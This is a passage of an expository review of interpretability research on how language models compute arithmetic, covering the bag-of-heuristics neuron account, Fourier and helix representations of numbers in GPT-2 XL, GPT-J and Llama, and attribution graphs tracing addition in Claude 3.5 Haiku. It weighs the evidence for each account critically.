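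By this rule, 91% of the top neurons implement at least one heuristic. That is weaker evidence than it appears, because a threshold of 0.6 is easier to meet for broad heuristics than for narrow ones. Only about 9% of subtraction prompts have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron unrelated to that range would score about 0.09. But half of the prompts have an even first operand, so an unrelated neuron would score about 0.5 on "the first operand is even", and a neuron could pass with an odd first operand in 40% of its strongest prompts. The rule also compares every neuron with a long list of ranges, remainders and digit patterns, so each neuron has many chances to match.

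In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) later applied the rule, with the same threshold, to three Llama 3 models on questions written in symbols, words and code.

### How weak votes single out 158

None of these heuristics is enough on its own to answer "226 − 68 =". A neuron that promotes every number from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates, and one that promotes every number ending in 8 leaves 100 candidates below 1,000. The tally below uses invented weights for illustration. Four heuristics fit the prompt, and each adds 1 to the logit of every number it favours.

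| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Between 130 and 160 | Ends in 8 | Even | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Of the numbers from 0 to 999, only 158 gets four votes, but nine others get three and 116 get two. Based on these votes alone, the probability of 158 would be only about 2%. It would still be the top answer, though a small disturbance could change that. If five neurons implement each heuristic, each column adds 5 instead of 1, and the probability of 158 rises to 94%. Many weak contributions can therefore produce a confident answer if they overlap on the right number.

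The tally also shows that heuristics can be redundant. Without the "even" column, 158 still wins by three votes to two, because every number that ends in 8 is even. If the "ends in 8" column is removed instead, 158 ties with 150, 152, 154, 156 and 160.

In the real model, the contributions are much less uniform. A neuron's activity varies from prompt to prompt, and its value vector promotes some numbers in its range more than others.

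### Removing heuristics

A neuron can match a pattern without having much influence on the answer, so Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments. In the first, they removed one heuristic at a time by setting all of its neurons to zero. They tested each removal on 100 prompts that fit the heuristic and 100 that did not, all of which the model had previously answered correctly. If a heuristic's neurons help the model answer prompts that fit it, removing the neurons for an even first operand should reduce accuracy more on prompts like "226 − 68 =" than on prompts like "225 − 68 =".

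For most heuristics, removing the heuristic lowered accuracy more on the prompts that fit it than on other prompts. Accuracy on the fitting prompts fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, so the model still answered about two thirds of them correctly.

The researchers give two reasons why the drop was not larger. First, some neurons don't activate on many of the prompts that fit their label, so removing them has no effect on those prompts. Second, each prompt fits several heuristics, so when one is removed, the others still promote the right answer, as they do in the tally without the "even" column.

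The second experiment removed many heuristics at once. For each prompt, the researchers used the operands and the correct answer to identify which heuristics should apply, then removed the neurons that best matched those heuristics, up to a fixed number. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons from heuristics that did not apply. In all four models, accuracy fell much further when they removed neurons from the heuristics that should apply. The effect was clearest in the two versions of Llama 3.

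This is better evidence for the labels than the 91% figure. The researchers could use arithmetic and the list of labels to pick out the neurons that mattered for a particular prompt, without looking at the model's activity on that prompt. If the labels were mostly chance matches, disabling either set of neurons should have done similar damage.

The experiment provides less evidence about how the neurons work together. Many of the chosen neurons directly promote the correct answer, and removing those that most strongly promote 158 should make 158 less likely regardless of what activated them. The neurons might respond independently, or they might be the last step of an organised calculation.

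### The heuristics during training

In the modular-addition network, a general procedure replaced memorised answers late in training. Nikankin and colleagues looked for a similar change in Pythia-6.9B, which trained for 143,000 steps. They examined copies of the model saved every 10,000 steps, starting with the copy from step 23,000, the earliest they considered reasonably good at arithmetic.

They began by checking when the finished model's heuristics first appeared. For each neuron labeled in that model, they tested whether it had the same label in copies saved earlier in training. The share of neurons with matching labels rose gradually over training.

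Earlier copies also had heuristics that later disappeared. To see how important these were, the researchers measured the faithfulness of each copy's circuit with all of its heuristic neurons and again with only those that lasted until the end. The lasting ones accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total contribution on average, so the lost ones were less important.

Nikankin and colleagues repeated the second ablation experiment on each copy, using 50 correctly answered prompts per operator. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons did much less damage. On their project page, they take this as evidence that a separate algorithmic mechanism is unlikely.

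However, the history leaves out the first 16% of training, when the model might have memorised sums before it developed any heuristics. An ablation test might also miss a general procedure that was still forming, because it contributed too little to the answers.

The choice of model is a bigger problem. The researchers used Pythia-6.9B because copies saved during its training are public, but the finished model gets 30% of additions right, 27% of multiplications and 4% of subtractions. Its 75% on division overstates its ability, because the answer to about half of the division prompts is 0. A model that never learned to subtract may well have found no algorithm for it, but Llama 3 8B, which gets 96% of subtractions right, could have developed differently.

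### Does this rule out an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues state their conclusion more firmly in the abstract than in the introduction. In the introduction, they write that language models "may not be employing a single, cohesive algorithm". In the abstract, they write that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". They also suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture, rather than adjustments to a finished model.

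The case against memorisation is good, because there are far fewer important neurons than questions and many of these neurons respond to thousands of prompts each. The case against an algorithm depends more on what the researchers did not find. They showed that neurons with narrow patterns are necessary and that a fairly small number of them are enough. But the neurons in the modular-addition networks would pass similar tests, and together those neurons carry out an algorithm.

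The researchers also cite the model's mistakes as evidence against an algorithm, which should give the right answer every time. Llama 3 8B gets 97% of additions right but only 84% of multiplications, so it does not multiply by a perfect procedure. The argument is weaker for addition, because a person who adds in columns also slips occasionally, and a network might run a general procedure with some noise. When the researchers compared right and wrong answers, the errors seemed to come from weak support for the right answer rather than a lack of heuristics, which would fit either a set of heuristics or a noisy general procedure.

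The circuit search uses only prompts the model answers correctly, which makes mistakes hard to study. This excludes few prompts for Llama 3 8B, but GPT-J gets 9% of subtractions right, so the circuit describes only how it handles those. It may handle the rest the same way and get them wrong, or it may do something else.

The heuristics also show signs of order. A bag of heuristics has no fixed sequence, but indirect heuristics supply information to later layers, which implies at least two steps. The paper gives labels for sixteen randomly chosen neurons, four for each operator. The five labeled only for operands are all in layers 16 and 17, while most of the others are in layer 24 or later. Sixteen neurons are too few to settle anything, but the pattern is consistent with a model that first classified the operands by size and digits and then combined this information into properties of the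 result. That would still fall well short of a complete algorithm. Describing one would require identifying which operand neurons feed which result neurons and showing that the connections follow a general rule.

### Categories that people chose

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the heuristic types themselves by looking at activation patterns. The model may use distinctions that people don't find natural. The researchers could not clearly describe the patterns of the 9% of important neurons they left unlabeled, and they say these neurons may also belong to the bag of heuristics. Conversely, listing many similar types can make a simple system look like a collection of unrelated parts.

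Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They applied a different method to a closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100. For each neuron, they estimated how much it contributed to each answer, then measured how well that contribution separated sums with a certain property, such as ending in 7, from all other sums.

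They found neurons that did this very well for each of the ten possible last digits, and others for the tens digit, though these were noisier and might instead track the approximate size of the sum. But when they looked for neurons that track remainders after division by 2 through 9, they found almost nothing except one neuron for odd and even sums and one for multiples of 5. Both properties depend only on the last digit. For divisors such as 3 and 7, no neuron did much better than chance.

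This result supports the digit patterns and, less directly, the ranges. It also suggests that for addition, the long list of possible remainders could shrink to a few that fit base ten. But it doesn't apply to every operator. The neuron for multiples of 8 came from subtraction, and Nikankin and colleagues found another in multiplication whose ten most promoted numbers are all multiples of 13. Such a neuron makes sense there because a product is a multiple of 13 whenever one of its factors is.

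Addition neurons look less like unrelated rules if most of them follow base ten. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report that just 28 neurons do most of the addition in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and that these neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

### Digits inside a single token

People usually subtract 68 from 226 one column of digits at a time. Llama 3 produces 158 as a single token, so a researcher can't tell from the output whether it works column by column. If it does, the neurons for each column might look like separate heuristics.

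*Modular Arithmetic* tests this idea. It sorts neurons into units, tens and hundreds groups by how well their activity distinguishes the small sums in each column. In 347 + 231, for example, the small sum in the units column is 7 + 1. The researchers then ran the model on 347 + 231 but gave the units group the activity it had on 261 + 512. If that group handles only the units, the answer should change from 578 to 573.

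In Llama 3 8B, such a swap changed the model's answer to exactly the predicted number in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer or changed more than one digit. The groups contain about 60% of the neurons in a typical layer, which makes them much larger than the circuits of Nikankin and colleagues. Swapping so many neurons is a blunt intervention, but changing one digit without the other two would be hard unless the model handled them at least partly separately.

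The paper also examines individual neurons in each group and finds familiar heuristics. A neuron for even results belongs to the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 belongs to the hundreds group. The paper suggests that heuristics may be parts of the column circuits, so that the two descriptions apply to the same neurons at different scales. It describes this as preliminary because the analysis relied on inspection by eye and covered only the 20 highest-ranked neurons per group in each layer.

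Processing each column independently does not work for all addition problems, because a carry from one column changes the next. The main experiments in *Modular Arithmetic* deliberately left out problems where columns affect each other, so they do not cover 226 − 68, which requires borrowing twice.

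## Addition by rotation in pretrained language models

A neuron that activates for even results follows a pattern that repeats every two numbers, and one that activates for results ending in 8 follows a pattern that repeats every ten. Small networks that add by rotation use repeating patterns like these to place numbers on circles, so several research groups have looked for such circles in pretrained models. They found that these models also place numbers on circles, but it is harder to show that the models add by rotation.

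### Fast and slow waves in GPT-2 XL

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrow task) to answer questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260 so that every answer was a single token. It then got 99.7% of unseen questions right.

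The researchers applied the logit lens to the output of each attention layer and each MLP. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, while many other MLPs raised the scores of numbers close to 108. A Fourier transform split these scores into waves. A slow wave, with a period longer than about 10, raises the scores across a whole region of the number line. A fast wave raises the score of every number with a certain remainder, and the strongest fast waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Both kinds of layer produced fast waves, but only the MLPs produced strong slow ones.

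To see which waves the answers depended on, the researchers filtered them out of the layers' outputs and measured accuracy again:

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Most of the useful slow waves come from the MLPs, and most of the useful fast waves come from attention. The MLPs also provide a partial backup for attention's fast waves. Removing the MLPs' fast waves lowers performance by less than 2 points when attention is intact, but by 51 points when attention's fast waves are also removed.

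### Where the waves come from

The number embeddings of GPT-2 XL and other pretrained models contain the same fast waves. To test whether pretraining matters, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on the addition questions from random starting weights. It reached 94.4% accuracy but developed no fast waves, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, reached only 54.0% from a random start. With pretrained embeddings that were kept frozen during training, it reached 100% in all five runs. So GPT-2 small could learn to add when given a good encoding of numbers, but it did not learn that encoding from the addition questions alone.

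The modular-addition networks learned their circles without any pretraining. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to the task. Addition modulo 113 wraps around, so a circle suits it. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers on ordinary sums below 1,000, with one token per number. These sums never wrap around, and the encodings the transformers learned varied with the training method and the random start. Other transformers were trained on numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokeniser splits into groups of three. Each group of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a carry, and every run developed clear periods of 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, the remainders for 3, 5 and 15 became readable.

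Ordinary text also produces waves, because some numbers, such as round ones, are more common than others. Even a plain list of how often each number occurs has peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues found these peaks in every language model they examined, and in older word embeddings that cannot do arithmetic.

They also showed that a peak at some period does not guarantee that a probe can read the corresponding remainder. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text and used linear probes to read each number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect), the transformer scored 85 and the LSTM about 0, although the LSTM had the stronger wave at period 10. This can happen, for example, if a model represents each number by its last digit plus three times the number of tens in it. The last digit adds a pattern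 that repeats every ten numbers, which produces a peak at period 10. But 37, 44 and 51 all get the value 16, so the value does not determine the last digit.

Usable circles seem to come partly from the contexts numbers appear in. When Fu and colleagues exchanged the numbers in one text for those in another, the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29, while the peaks stayed the same. They count the earlier work on GPT-2 XL among studies that inferred too much from peaks. The filter experiment avoids this objection because it removed the waves and measured the effect on the answers, but it used a model fine-tuned for addition. For GPT-J and Phi-2, which had only four solved examples in the prompt, the main evidence is that the same periods appear in the late layers.

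### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied models without fine-tuning them. Of the 10,000 possible additions of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. The paper concentrates on GPT-J because its MLP neurons are simpler than Llama's.

They first looked at GPT-J's internal state after its first layer. A Fourier transform gave peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, and the direction in which the states varied most was close to a straight line from 0 to 99. They combined the line and the circles into one formula:

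helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The brackets hold nine numbers that depend only on a. The matrix C, which the researchers fitted separately for each layer, converts them into a vector in the residual stream. The representation is called a "helix" because, with one circle and the line, the numbers would wind upwards like a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark included the period of 100 partly because the wave with that period was strong and partly because people count in tens.

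In this encoding, adding two numbers means adding their angles on each circle, as in the Clock algorithm. For 27 + 48 = 75, the angles are:

| Period | 27 | 48 | Sum of the angles | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 360°, or 0° | 0° |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 540°, or 180° | 180° |
| 100 | 97.2° | 172.8° | 270° | 270° |

All four periods divide 100, so 175 has the same angles as 75, but the line gives 175 a larger value. Many of GPT-J's late neurons also promote answers in waves with a period of about 200, which may help distinguish such numbers too.

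Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the line is enough on its own by fitting a very accurate line to GPT-J's encoding and adding numbers along it. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. A small error in position on a line through 100 numbers turns 75 into 76, but it does less harm on a circle with a period of 2 or 5, where neighbouring numbers are far apart.

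### Does GPT-J use the helix?

To test this, the researchers used activation patching at the position of the first operand. They ran GPT-J on a′ + b, replaced its internal state for a′ with the helix formula's vector for a, and measured how much the logit of a + b rose. They compared the formula with four alternatives: the model's real state for a, the circles without the line, a polynomial with nine terms, and the nine principal components (the nine directions in which the model's states for different numbers vary most). They repeated the test on five other tasks. The table gives the rise in the correct answer's logit at the best layer.

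| Task | Real state | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

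For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real state and clearly beats the principal components. The line adds little to the circles. But the helix does worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the equation. Solving the equation only requires the model to repeat a, so GPT-J's encoding of a number evidently contains useful information that the helix omits.

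Several controls make overfitting unlikely. The helix still outperformed the principal components when the researchers fitted it to 80% of the numbers and patched in the other 20%. It stopped working when they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting. Removing the helix directions from the model's state did about as much damage as removing the whole state.

These tests are about how GPT-J encodes an operand. A bag of heuristics would also need an encoding, and neurons that respond to even numbers or to a particular last digit could easily use a circular one. The case for an algorithm therefore depends on what GPT-J does with the encoding.

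### Four steps from operands to answer

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition in GPT-J, whose 28 layers they number from 0 to 27, as follows:

1. The model encodes a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for a + b, with some help from attention.
4. MLPs 19 to 27, and a few more heads, turn that helix into logits.

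The most important evidence is that the helix for the sum appears at the last position. At some layers, patching in the helix's nine terms restores the answer better than patching in 27 principal components of the real state.

The researchers then sorted the components by what they do. Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads has 84% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20 bring in the operands, five late heads take the finished sum from earlier MLPs and pass it to the output, and the other four do some of both. Late heads like these could also explain why GPT-2 XL did worse without the fast waves from attention, since a layer can pass on a wave that another layer computed. MLPs 14 to 18 affect the answer mainly through later layers, and their outputs fit the helix for the sum better and better. From layer 19 on, the fit gets worse and more of the effect goes directly to the logits.

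At the level of neurons, 4,587 of them, or 1% of the total, were enough to complete 80% of prompts when all the others had their average activity. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the input to each of these neurons with a formula made of straight lines and waves:

input(a, b) = the sum, over t = a, b and a + b, of c·t + Σ c′·cos(2π(t − d)/T)

Here T is 2, 5, 10 or 100, and each term has its own constants c, c′ and d. When the researchers replaced the real inputs with the fitted ones, the neurons kept about 75% of their performance. The formula simplifies the description of each neuron, using 27 constants to describe its responses to 10,000 sums. The waves in a and b make up the larger part of the fit for neurons in MLPs 14 to 18, and the waves in a + b make up the larger part from MLP 19 onwards.

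### The missing step

Between the second step and the fourth, GPT-J has to turn waves in a and waves in b into waves in a + b. Clock and Pizza differ in how they do this. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate the computation. They call the mechanism a Clock because of the inputs and outputs of MLPs 14 to 18. These could also fit a Pizza, or a large set of neurons that each handle some combinations of operands.

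The evidence is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. The helix fits its operands well, but patching in the helix for the sum has less effect than in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because each of its MLP neurons multiplies two values computed from the residual stream. They also note that some of the Llama neurons that Nikankin and colleagues published look unlike any they found in GPT-J. They write that the Clock could be one of several methods that even a single model uses together.

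### Months and hours in base ten

Feucht and colleagues looked more closely at how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Earlier work had shown that language models arrange the months in a circle of twelve, but Llama does not find the answer by turning that circle six steps, which would take August straight to February.

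Llama's mistakes already suggest this. It was right every time when the answer fell in the same calendar year, but only 55% of the time when the count went past December. The two cases would be equally easy if Llama added on a circle of twelve months.

To locate the addition, the researchers searched for a few directions in the residual stream that carry a single quantity, such as the starting month. If they have the right directions for the starting month, replacing the activity along them in "two months after April" with the activity from "six months after October" should change the answer to December, which is two months after October. Just before the MLP in layer 18, such swaps worked about 93% of the time for the starting month and 98% for the number of months to add. Just after that MLP, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the researchers could swap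 the answer instead. The results for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums changed at the same layer.

They then swapped activity between the addition and months tasks. Activity from "6 + 8 =" made Llama answer February on the months task. Activity from a months question made Llama answer an addition prompt with the matching sum, such as 14, more than 60% of the time, and never with a month. This worked even for months questions that Llama got wrong. For "twenty months after October", for example, the hidden sum was the correct 30, and Llama made its mistake later, when it converted 30 to a month. The swap revealed the correct sum for 63% of the months questions that Llama answered incorrectly.

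The count of sums above includes an odd error, in which activity that should have produced 14 sometimes produced 114. The two numbers are at the same place on every circle whose period divides 100, so one would expect this error from a model that had worked out the circles but lacked a clear signal for the hundreds. But a column-by-column method with no information about the hundreds could make the same error.

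### How 28 neurons add

The 28 neurons in layer 18 are those whose value vectors overlap unusually strongly with the directions that carry the sum. When Feucht and colleagues set these neurons to zero, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they kept these neurons and zeroed every other neuron in that layer's MLP, accuracy was 86%. The other layers worked normally in both tests, so the 28 neurons are not a complete adding circuit. Most of the new errors came from sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the researchers missed some neurons with long periods.

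These neurons provide part of the step that was missing in GPT-J. A Llama neuron's activation is the product of two readings of the residual stream, one of which first passes through a function that mostly suppresses negative values. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that depends mainly on the starting time and another that depends mainly on the number of hours to add. The angle-addition identities require this kind of product, a function of a multiplied by a function of b. In one such neuron, one reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other is high when the number of hours leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5.

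Each neuron of this kind has a value vector that points to one place on the period-5 circle, and it adds more or less of that vector depending on the question, so no single neuron computes the sum. For "four hours after 18:00", the contributions of the period-5 neurons add up to a vector that points close to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. Groups of neurons with other periods do the same on their own circles. For ordinary sums such as "18 + 4 =", however, both readings in every neuron depend on both operands. Llama may already have partly combined the two numbers by layer 18.

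Feucht and colleagues also tried to set the sum directly. They trained probes on ordinary addition to find the circles, then used them to move the model's state to a chosen number during the other tasks. On average the answers changed to match, but only when the researchers made the circles ten times their natural size, and for some prompts, such as "three months after January", the intervention largely failed. Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers work, acknowledges this in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, which calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". The researchers also do not know why Llama seems to number weekdays from an odd starting point, with Monday acting as 5 in one experiment.

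*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) treats the 28 neurons as a general and reliable algorithm. Their reuse across four tasks is good evidence that the mechanism is general, but "reliable" is harder to defend, given the 86% and the trouble with setting the sum directly. Queloz and Beckmann also stress that each part is ambiguous by itself. For example, the period-5 circle cannot distinguish 14 from 4, 9 or 19. Only its overlap with other circles determines the answer, which is also how a bag of heuristics singles out an answer.

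### The same neurons under two descriptions

The two accounts cover much the same models, and both trace addition to a small share of the MLP neurons at the last position. Most of the heuristics have a counterpart in waves:

| Heuristic | Description in waves |
|---|---|
| The result is even | Period 2 in a + b |
| The first operand is even | Period 2 in a |
| The result ends in 8 | Periods 2, 5 and 10 in a + b, all with a peak at 8 |
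| The result is between 150 and 180 | Mainly slow waves in a + b |
| The operands are equal | None in the formula for GPT-J, which has no waves in a − b |
| The result is 1, 2, 7 or 8 (division) | No simple one |

The third row shows how waves can produce a rule about last digits. Suppose three waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 all reach their maximum of 1 at the number 8. They add up to 3 for any number that ends in 8, and to 0.5 or less for every other number. A neuron that receives this total and stays inactive unless the total exceeds 0.5 responds only to numbers ending in 8. A plot of its activity would therefore show a digit rule, even though its input is a sum of three waves.

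A translation like this is always possible with enough waves, since any pattern over a finite set of numbers is a sum of waves. The rotation account is the more specific claim that a few periods suffice and that they follow base ten. There is good evidence for this claim. Arora and colleagues found hardly any addition neurons for remainders other than those that depend on the last digit, and Fu and colleagues found that probes for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 stay near chance. But both results also fit a bag of heuristics whose rules concern decimal digits.

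The accounts also agree on the order of events. In the Llama neurons that Nikankin and colleagues labeled, responses to operands came before responses to results, as in GPT-J. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) could read the sum almost perfectly from layer 19 of Llama 3 8B Instruct, just after the layer where Feucht and colleagues locate the addition. The rotation account has more support on this point, because votes that accumulate in no fixed order would not require an intermediate sum that later layers convert into an answer.

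### Evidence that could separate the readings

Many of the best-known results do not distinguish one rotation procedure from many rules that use periodic features. Both explanations predict peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, and both predict that removing the neurons for even results will hurt sums with even results most.

Rotation and a collection of separate rules differ in how neurons with the same period should relate to each other. To rotate correctly for every pair of numbers, the neurons must together cover the whole circle, and each neuron's value vector must point to the place on the circle that matches its inputs. Separate rules could leave gaps and duplicates. Yip and colleagues measured this coordination in small modular-addition networks and found it nearly complete. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted each neuron in GPT-J separately, so their 75% figure is not evidence of coordination.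 In Llama, Feucht and colleagues show groups of neurons that jointly point to roughly the right angle, which favours rotation. But they also describe a neuron for even sums that activates only when both inputs are even. Two odd numbers also have an even sum, at the same point on the period-2 circle, so this neuron by itself looks more like a narrow rule.

Another test is to replace the whole computation with the formula. In the network that added modulo 113, replacing most of the MLP neurons' activity with the formula left accuracy unchanged. In GPT-J, using the fitted inputs reduces performance by about a quarter, and nobody has shown whether the loss comes from imprecise fits or from neurons that do something other than rotation. Researchers could also turn all of the first operand's circles by the amount that corresponds to adding 3. If the model adds by rotation, its answer should increase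 by 3 whatever the second operand is. The closest existing experiments are the attempts to set Llama's sum directly. Their uneven results are some evidence against a single uniform procedure, but the changes were ten times the natural size and may have disturbed the model in other ways.

A procedure should also work on numbers outside the range where researchers found it, as long as the model encodes them in the same way. GPT-J seems not to encode them in the same way, because its encoding jumps at 100, where numbers gain a third digit. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), training made the remainders of the operands and the sum easier to read from a model's internal state, yet accuracy still collapsed when the numbers had more digits than those in training. A good encoding is therefore not enough for a general procedure, although the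 collapse could come from either the encoding or the procedure, since longer numbers test both at once.

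## Separate computations for rough size and exact digits

In GPT-2 XL, slow waves favour numbers close to the right answer, and fast waves favour numbers with the right remainder. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, seems to divide addition similarly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how it adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path estimates the size of the sum, another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), explains the method and analyses the same sum in more detail.

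### Attribution graphs

A single neuron in a large model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. The Anthropic researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the output of Haiku's MLPs using 30 million simpler units, called features. On average, only 235 are active at a token. The researchers label a feature based on what activates it, for example "the sum ends in 5".

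To study one prompt, they keep Haiku's attention patterns fixed and add a correction wherever the features' output differs from that of the real MLPs. The corrected version gives exactly the same answer as Haiku on that prompt. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and corrections:

contribution of feature s to feature t = activity of s × weight from s to t

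An attribution graph is a diagram with features as points and these contributions as arrows. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove those with little influence on the answer. They then manually group features with similar roles.

### From 36 + 59 to 95

Addition makes feature labels easier to check. The researchers recorded each feature's activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted it as a grid, as Nikankin and colleagues had done for neurons. Using only examples of ordinary text, the researchers had wrongly thought that a feature for "6 plus 9" responded to any sum ending in 5.

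The main steps for 36 + 59 are:

| Step | Size path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| Read an operand | Add a number near 57 | Add a number ending in 9 |
| Combine the operands | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 |
| Describe the sum | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The labels in the size path are approximate, so 57 and 60 can both stand for 59. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a third path with intermediate precision, so the two-path account is a simplification. Together, the paths activate a feature for sums whose last two digits are 95, and this feature promotes the answer.

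The middle row is necessary because a feature that adds up its inputs can't detect a particular sum in one step. Suppose a feature is active when f(a) + g(b) is above some threshold, where f(a) and g(b) are the contributions of the first and second operands. To detect sums of 5, it must be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so f(1) + g(4) and f(2) + g(3) must both be above the threshold. But the same four terms make up f(1) + g(3) and f(2) + g(4), so at least one of these must be above it too, and the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

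Haiku gets around this with what the researchers call lookup-table features. One responds to 6 and 9, another to 7 and 8, and both feed into features for sums ending in 5. Many people likewise memorise the sums of single digits. The argument doesn't apply, however, to units like the Llama neurons that Feucht and colleagues studied, which multiply two readings and so can combine operands in other ways.

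### Testing the links

The graph describes the replacement network, so the researchers tested it by changing activity in Haiku itself. They reversed the sign of one group of features at a time and measured the effect on later features and on the answer.

When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, most of the last-digit path weakened, but the estimate near 92 stayed mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98, with the 9 in the tens place unchanged. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. The final 8 would fit Haiku using 9 for both numbers, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, Haiku answered 91, whereas 6 + 6 would give a final 2.

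In the reverse experiment, suppressing the operands' rough sizes weakened the size path but left the last-digit path unchanged. This is good evidence that the paths are largely separate, since the researchers could disturb either one without affecting the other.

The intervention evidence is much weaker for each individual arrow in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once, and they chose the layer where the change had the largest effect. Some effects on nearby features also match the graph automatically because of how the intervention works. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's answers as the most important evidence.

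### What the graph leaves out

The features reproduce Haiku's MLPs with a normalised error of 21.7%. The corrections make up the difference, but nobody can interpret them. The researchers also ran the features without corrections in a smaller 18-layer model. On prompts where the model was right but not very confident, the most likely next token stayed the same only 50% of the time.

Simplifying a graph with the default settings removes about nine tenths of its points and reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%. Because the method holds attention fixed, a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why. Lindsey and colleagues say they gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation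 even on short prompts.

These are general figures, and addition is one of the clearer cases. Still, the graph is better evidence that the two paths exist than that nothing else contributes.

### The same feature outside explicit sums

The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no request for a sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, one observation began at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active where Haiku predicted that this observation would end at minute 45. It was also active in a table where costs rose from $26,880 to $35,820, which is roughly 26 + 9 in thousands.

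Haiku also used features from ordinary addition to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, 1995. The graph for this prediction contained five of the addition features, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

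Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate result. For "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, but other features detect that a multiplication follows, and Haiku outputs 27.

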